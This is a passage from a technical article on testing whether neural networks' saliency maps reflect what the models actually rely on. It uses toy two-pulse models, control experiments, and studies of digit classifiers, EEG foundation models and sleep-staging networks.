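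The table compares the two models with a map that ignores the model, such as the output of an edge filter. The percentages are illustrative. They follow from the formulas above, not from an experiment, and show how often each model gives the recording's original label. The maps use absolute gradients.

| Version | Order model, % | Height model, % | Map of either model | Edge-filter map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
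| Unchanged | 100 | 100 | Both pulses | Both pulses |
| All pulses given height 1 | 100 | 50 | Both pulses | Both pulses |
| Heights exchanged between classes | 100 | 0 | Both pulses | Both pulses |
| Noise with standard deviation 0.5 | 96 | 75 | Both pulses | Pulses and noise |
| Halves swapped | 0 | 100 | Both pulses | Both pulses |
| Phases randomised | 50 | 50 | Where the pulses were | Whole recording |
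| Unchanged, random weights in the model | About 50 | About 50 | Whole recording | Both pulses |

The order model and the height model make different predictions, but their maps are the same in every row. After the weights are randomised, the edge filter's map still highlights the pulses even though the model no longer uses them, which shows that the map does not track what the model uses.

Swapping the halves is especially informative because it lowers the order model's accuracy to 0 per cent. Damaging the recordings would only push accuracy towards 50 per cent, the rate expected from guessing. To be wrong every time, the model must still be detecting the order of the halves, which is now reversed.

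Randomising the phases is a weaker test of order because it spreads each pulse over the whole recording, which destroys the pulse heights as well as their order. Both models' accuracy falls to chance. This does show that neither model uses only the power spectrum, because such a model would keep its accuracy.

The structural model's advantage in the noise row depends on the pulse heights. If the shorter pulses had a height of only 0.1 and the height model's threshold were 1.1, then under the same noise the height model would be right 84 per cent of the time and the structural model 80 per cent.

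A real network may use both order and height and get, say, 30 per cent right after the swap, so the percentages are more useful than a verdict that it uses one or the other. It may also fail on an altered version because it saw nothing similar in training. To check this, one can train a second network on recordings in which order and height vary independently. If that network classifies the altered recordings by order, they still contain the information about order.

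Swapping the pulse heights puts the two cues in conflict, as cue-conflict images do, while giving all pulses the same height removes the height cue. Using both versions helps distinguish a preference for a cue from reliance on it.

### Controls

The two-pulse models are simple enough that a reader can tell what they compute from their formulas. With a trained network, a saliency map or a drop in accuracy can have several other causes, and each control rules out one of them.

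| Control | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| Train networks with the feature informative, uninformative and absent | The map highlights the feature only because it is conspicuous |
| Compute an edge or brightness map with no network | The input alone would produce the map |
| Randomise the weights | The input and the architecture would produce it without training |
| Train from several seeds (random starting points) | The pattern is an accident of one training run |
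| Use several smoothing scales | The choice of $\sigma$ produced the pattern |
| Replace the region, and a control region, with matched noise | Any loss of that size, or the unnatural gap, would change the output |
| Report accuracy at every noise level | The map stayed steady after the network had stopped working |

The first control is needed because, in the watermark study, the logo attracted high scores even in networks that had never seen it in training. Clark and colleagues suspect that the same effect helps saliency maps look correct for Atari games, where the important objects stand out against plain backgrounds. They also warn that known-answer tests with conspicuous artificial lesions can make attribution methods look better than they are. In the two-pulse recordings, one could add other bumps of similar height that carry no information.

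The random seed used in training can greatly affect a network's saliency maps. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues trained LaBraM five times, with different seeds, to tell left-hand from right-hand movements, real or imagined. Two runs exceeded 70 per cent accuracy on new people, and three were close to chance. The maps of the successful and unsuccessful networks differed sharply, so a study with only one run could have reached either of two conclusions, depending on the seed.

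Matched noise has roughly the same strength and frequencies as the signal it replaces. The usual alternative is to fill the region with zeros, which can itself lower a model's accuracy. Širca, Alimardani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested six EEG foundation models on ten sets of recordings. One of the models, BrainOmni, lost 12.8 percentage points of accuracy when they set each electrode to zero with a probability of one half, but only 2.4 when they removed the electrodes from the input instead. Most of the loss therefore came from the zeros rather than the missing brain signals.

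If matched noise is hard to define, researchers can use several fills. *MorphoSHAP* reports that its results held up when the fill was blur, random noise, white, black or the image's average colour.

### Object and background

Adding noise to one part of an image at a time tests which parts a model relies on. *Saliency-R1* (2026) applies this test to a vision-language model trained with a reward based on its saliency maps. Compared with the model it started from, the trained model lost more accuracy when Gaussian noise covered the foreground and less when it covered the background. If training had only made the model more sensitive to noise, it would have lost more accuracy in both cases. The result supports the claim that training shifted the model's reliance towards the foreground, but it doesn't show whether the model uses the foreground's shape, colour or texture.

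A network may also be able to use a region without needing it. In *Time for a Background Check!*, Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020) tested 32 image classifiers. They masked the object to measure how well a network could predict from the background alone, and they removed or replaced the background to measure how well it could predict without it. More powerful networks did better on both tests, so the same network could seem to rely more on backgrounds if one reported the first test and less if one reported the second.

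Cohen and Gilmore (*ConwayNet*, 2026) combined noise tests with saliency maps. They added a rule to the layers of a network, modelled on Conway's Game of Life, in which a cell lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. Training can't change the rule, which adjusts each unit according to the activity around the same place in the layer's input. A small convolutional network with this rule recognised noisy handwritten digits much better, and its gradient maps concentrated on the digit.

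Cohen and Gilmore's controls show that resistance to noise and reliance on the digit do not always occur together, so the network's reliance on the digit may not be why it resists noise. They replaced the rule with a simple blur, which mixes a smoothed copy of a layer's input into its output, and with a filter from earlier work that contrasts each unit with its surroundings. The last column shows how many times higher the average score per pixel was on the digit than off it.

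| Added to the network | Clean accuracy, % | Noisy accuracy, % | Digit against background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.9 | 76.4 | 3.0 |
| Game of Life rule | 98.6 | 91.7 | 13 |
| Blur, weaker | 98.8 | 87.2 | 3.0 |
| Blur, stronger | 97.9 | 90.9 | 2.3 |
| Surround filter | 99.1 | 86.7 | 1.1 |

The stronger blur made the network almost as robust to noise as the Game of Life rule did, but its saliency maps were less concentrated on the digit than the ordinary network's. A network can therefore resist noise without its maps centring on the object.

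To test directly whether the networks relied on the digit, Cohen and Gilmore replaced its pixels with random noise, then replaced the same number of background pixels. With the Game of Life rule, the convolutional network's accuracy fell to 60.5 per cent with noise on the digit, but only to 96.3 per cent with noise on the background. The ordinary network's accuracy was higher with noise on the digit (74.4 per cent) than on the background (67.0 per cent), although its saliency map favoured the digit three to one.

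A fully connected network with the rule also failed the test. Its map favoured the digit about five to one, but noise on the background lowered the network's accuracy more (to 79.8 per cent) than noise on the digit did (to 85.3). When Cohen and Gilmore blocked the part of the gradient that passes through the fixed rule, the rest was almost zero. The map therefore showed the rule's sensitivity and nothing from the network's weights. This failure is some of the clearest evidence that an object-centred map doesn't establish that the network relies on the object.

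For the convolutional network with the rule, the noise test supports the claim that it relies on the digit more than on the background. The map adds less support than it seems to, because the same network already favoured the digit about eight to one with random weights, and an untrained network without the rule favoured it twelve to one. Training therefore accounts for only part of the focus on the digit.

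The picture's own brightness, used as a saliency map, would favour the digit far more than any of the networks' maps do. A pixel counts as part of the digit if it is brighter than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or next to such a pixel, so everything outside the digit is nearly black.

Conspicuousness affected even the most focused network. Cohen and Gilmore pasted a bright 10 × 10 pixel square into each picture, covering about 13 per cent of it. The square received 29 per cent of the Integrated Gradients scores with the rule and 49 per cent without it. It changed 17.0 per cent of the correct predictions with the rule and 21.3 per cent without it. The rule therefore reduced the square's share of the scores by about two fifths, but its effect on predictions by only about a fifth.

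These tests don't show that the network uses the digit's shape, because noise on the strokes destroys their brightness, edges and arrangement together. Shuffling pieces of the picture would separate arrangement from brightness, since it keeps all the bright pixels. One experiment does test a surface property, contrast. The network still classified 80 per cent of the pictures correctly when their contrast was reduced to one hundred-thousandth, which makes the digits invisible to people. The network's first layer rescales the contrast of every picture, so it can't be using absolute contrast.

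### Steady maps of brain recordings

Širca and colleagues also measured both accuracy and saliency maps under noise, so we can check whether a network still works when its map looks steady. The table gives balanced accuracy for the two networks whose maps they compared, on clean recordings and with noise about three times as strong as the signal. In the P300 task, the network has to detect the brain's response to a flash that the person is waiting for.

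| Task (accuracy from guessing, %) | REVE, % | NeuroRVQ, % | Maps under noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement (25) | 69 → 30 | 69 → 26 | More diffuse, still centred on the movement area |
| Imagined movement (50) | 83 → 59 | 81 → 60 | More diffuse, with new scores at the front |
| P300 (50) | 83 → 60 | 84 → 54 | Still focused on the back of the head |
| Eyes open or closed (50) | 80 → 65 | 86 → 80 | Little change |

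On the movement task, NeuroRVQ was right 26 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Nearly all its correct answers must have been luck, yet its map still centred on the part of the brain that controls movement. Someone who saw only the map might think the network was detecting movement there. Širca and colleagues drew these maps only from high-confidence correct answers, and acknowledge that the maps can't show what happens when predictions fail.

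BrainOmni, by contrast, lost the least accuracy to noise, an average of 6.3 points compared with 11.9 to 20.1 for the other networks, but its maps were the most diffuse. This may be because the network merges the electrodes early on, or because one of its steps interferes with the attribution method. The blurred digit networks also made robust predictions without focused maps.

The best evidence that a network relies on a region comes from removing that region. For every task, Širca and colleagues named a primary region that should carry the signal and a control region that should not. On the P300 task, setting the primary region to zero lowered the networks' performance by 7.5 to 17.6 percentage points, while doing the same to the control region lowered it by 0.4 to 5.2. The control region was defined with up to 16 electrodes and the primary region with up to 7, so the number of electrodes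 removed can't explain the larger drop. This is good evidence that the networks rely on signals from the middle of the back of the head.

Širca and colleagues also replaced the primary region's data with noise, filtered like the rest of the data and scaled to the typical strength of the intact electrodes. They used noise because, with gradient × input, a zeroed region would look empty on the map whether or not the network was sensitive to it. On the P300 task, the maps stayed concentrated at the back of the head, even though the middle electrodes there now contained only noise. The network may have used the intact electrodes on either side instead, or it may stay sensitive to the middle electrodes whatever they contain. In the second case, the map shows where evidence would affect the network's output, not where evidence was present.

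Measuring accuracy on the same altered recordings would help decide between these explanations, but the study used matched noise only for the maps. Its accuracy tests used zeros, removed electrodes or noise added to the signal.

Neither the maps nor the region tests show what the networks detect at the back of the head. A P300 response is a wave that peaks roughly 300 milliseconds after the flash, so its timing is the obvious structural feature to test. One could move the response to another time in the recording, which leaves its height and power spectrum unchanged, and separately change its height. Širca and colleagues say that their methods don't identify the features behind a prediction. They suggest sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's internal activity into many features that are each active only occasionally.

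Maps and region tests are more convincing together. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues' maps for the movement recordings in the PhysioNet collection pointed to eye movements. The maps of unsuccessful networks mainly highlighted electrodes near the eyes, and even those of successful networks highlighted the sides of the head, near brain areas linked to eye movement. Participants had probably looked towards the target on the screen. All six networks that Širca and colleagues tested on imagined movements from the same collection lost more accuracy without the control region than without the movement area.

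This result is consistent with the eye-movement explanation but doesn't prove it. The control region includes electrodes above the eyes and over the visual part of the brain, which would respond to a target on the left or right even if the eyes stayed still. Removing each group of electrodes separately would show which one matters.

### Templates for sleep stages

A network's design can provide evidence about structure that a saliency map can't. In *TRIER*, Lee, Hwang and Lee (2020) wanted networks to identify sleep stages as experts do, by recognising characteristic waveforms, which they call template patterns. They report that their method makes networks more robust to Gaussian noise, and that interpretations of the networks reveal the features experts use. The networks may resist noise because they recognise the shapes of these waves, but these results don't establish that.

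The method first trains a small network in which each filter $w$ slides along the recording and measures its similarity to the segment $x$ beneath it:

$$o=\frac{w\cdot x}{\|w\|\,\|x\|}$$

Doubling the segment's height doubles both the top and the bottom of this fraction, so the result stays the same. The filter therefore responds to the waveform's shape regardless of its amplitude. Because this follows from the formula, it is stronger evidence than any number of steady maps.

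But it applies only to the small network. Lee and colleagues then use the learned filters to initialize the first layer of existing sleep-staging networks. These networks normally use ordinary convolutions, whose response doubles when the signal doubles, and further training can change the filters. The final network would therefore need its own amplitude test.

The small network also has limited ability to detect the order of the pulses, because it keeps only each filter's best match anywhere in the recording. If one filter matches the upward pulse and another matches the downward pulse, they produce the same two numbers whichever pulse comes first. The network could learn the order only with a filter long enough to cover both pulses.

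A sleep-staging network should be robust to different changes depending on the sleep stage. Deep sleep is defined partly by the high amplitude of its slow waves, so a network that ignored amplitude would discard relevant information. Wakefulness appears as waves of 8 to 13 and 13 to 25 cycles per second, which the power spectrum captures well. Sleep spindles, by contrast, are short bursts of 12 to 15 cycles per second. Randomising the phases would spread a spindle over the whole recording but keep its total power, which should change the output of a network that detects bursts but not of one that measures power in that band.

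A saliency map that highlights a spindle is compatible with both networks. The map confirms the location an expert would have marked, but not that the network used the expert's reasoning.

### How strongly to word the claim

The table lists some common claims from weakest to strongest, with the least evidence that would justify each.

| Wording | Least evidence |
|---|---|
| "The map is stable at this noise level." | Maps of several noisy copies, a named measure of similarity, and the model's accuracy at that level. If the attribution method is itself random, also the difference between two maps of the same input. |
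| "The map depends on what the model learned." | A larger difference between the maps of trained and randomised networks than between those of two trained ones, and a comparison with an edge or brightness map. |
| "The model relies on this region." | A larger change in the output when matched noise replaces the region than when it replaces a control region of the same size. |
| "The model relies on this feature." | A change in the output when only that feature changes and the rest of the region stays the same. |
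| "The model relies on this structure." | A change in the output when the arrangement changes, and little or no change when amplitude, noise and other named surface properties do. |
| "Models trained this way rely on this structure." | The same results from several seeds and on new data. |

The last four claims are based on predictions, so they don't require a saliency map, though using one to help choose which region to test can save work.

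An accurate claim about structure would be that the order model's answer follows the order of the pulses at heights of 0.5 and 1, and that the model is still right 96 per cent of the time in noise with a standard deviation of 0.5.
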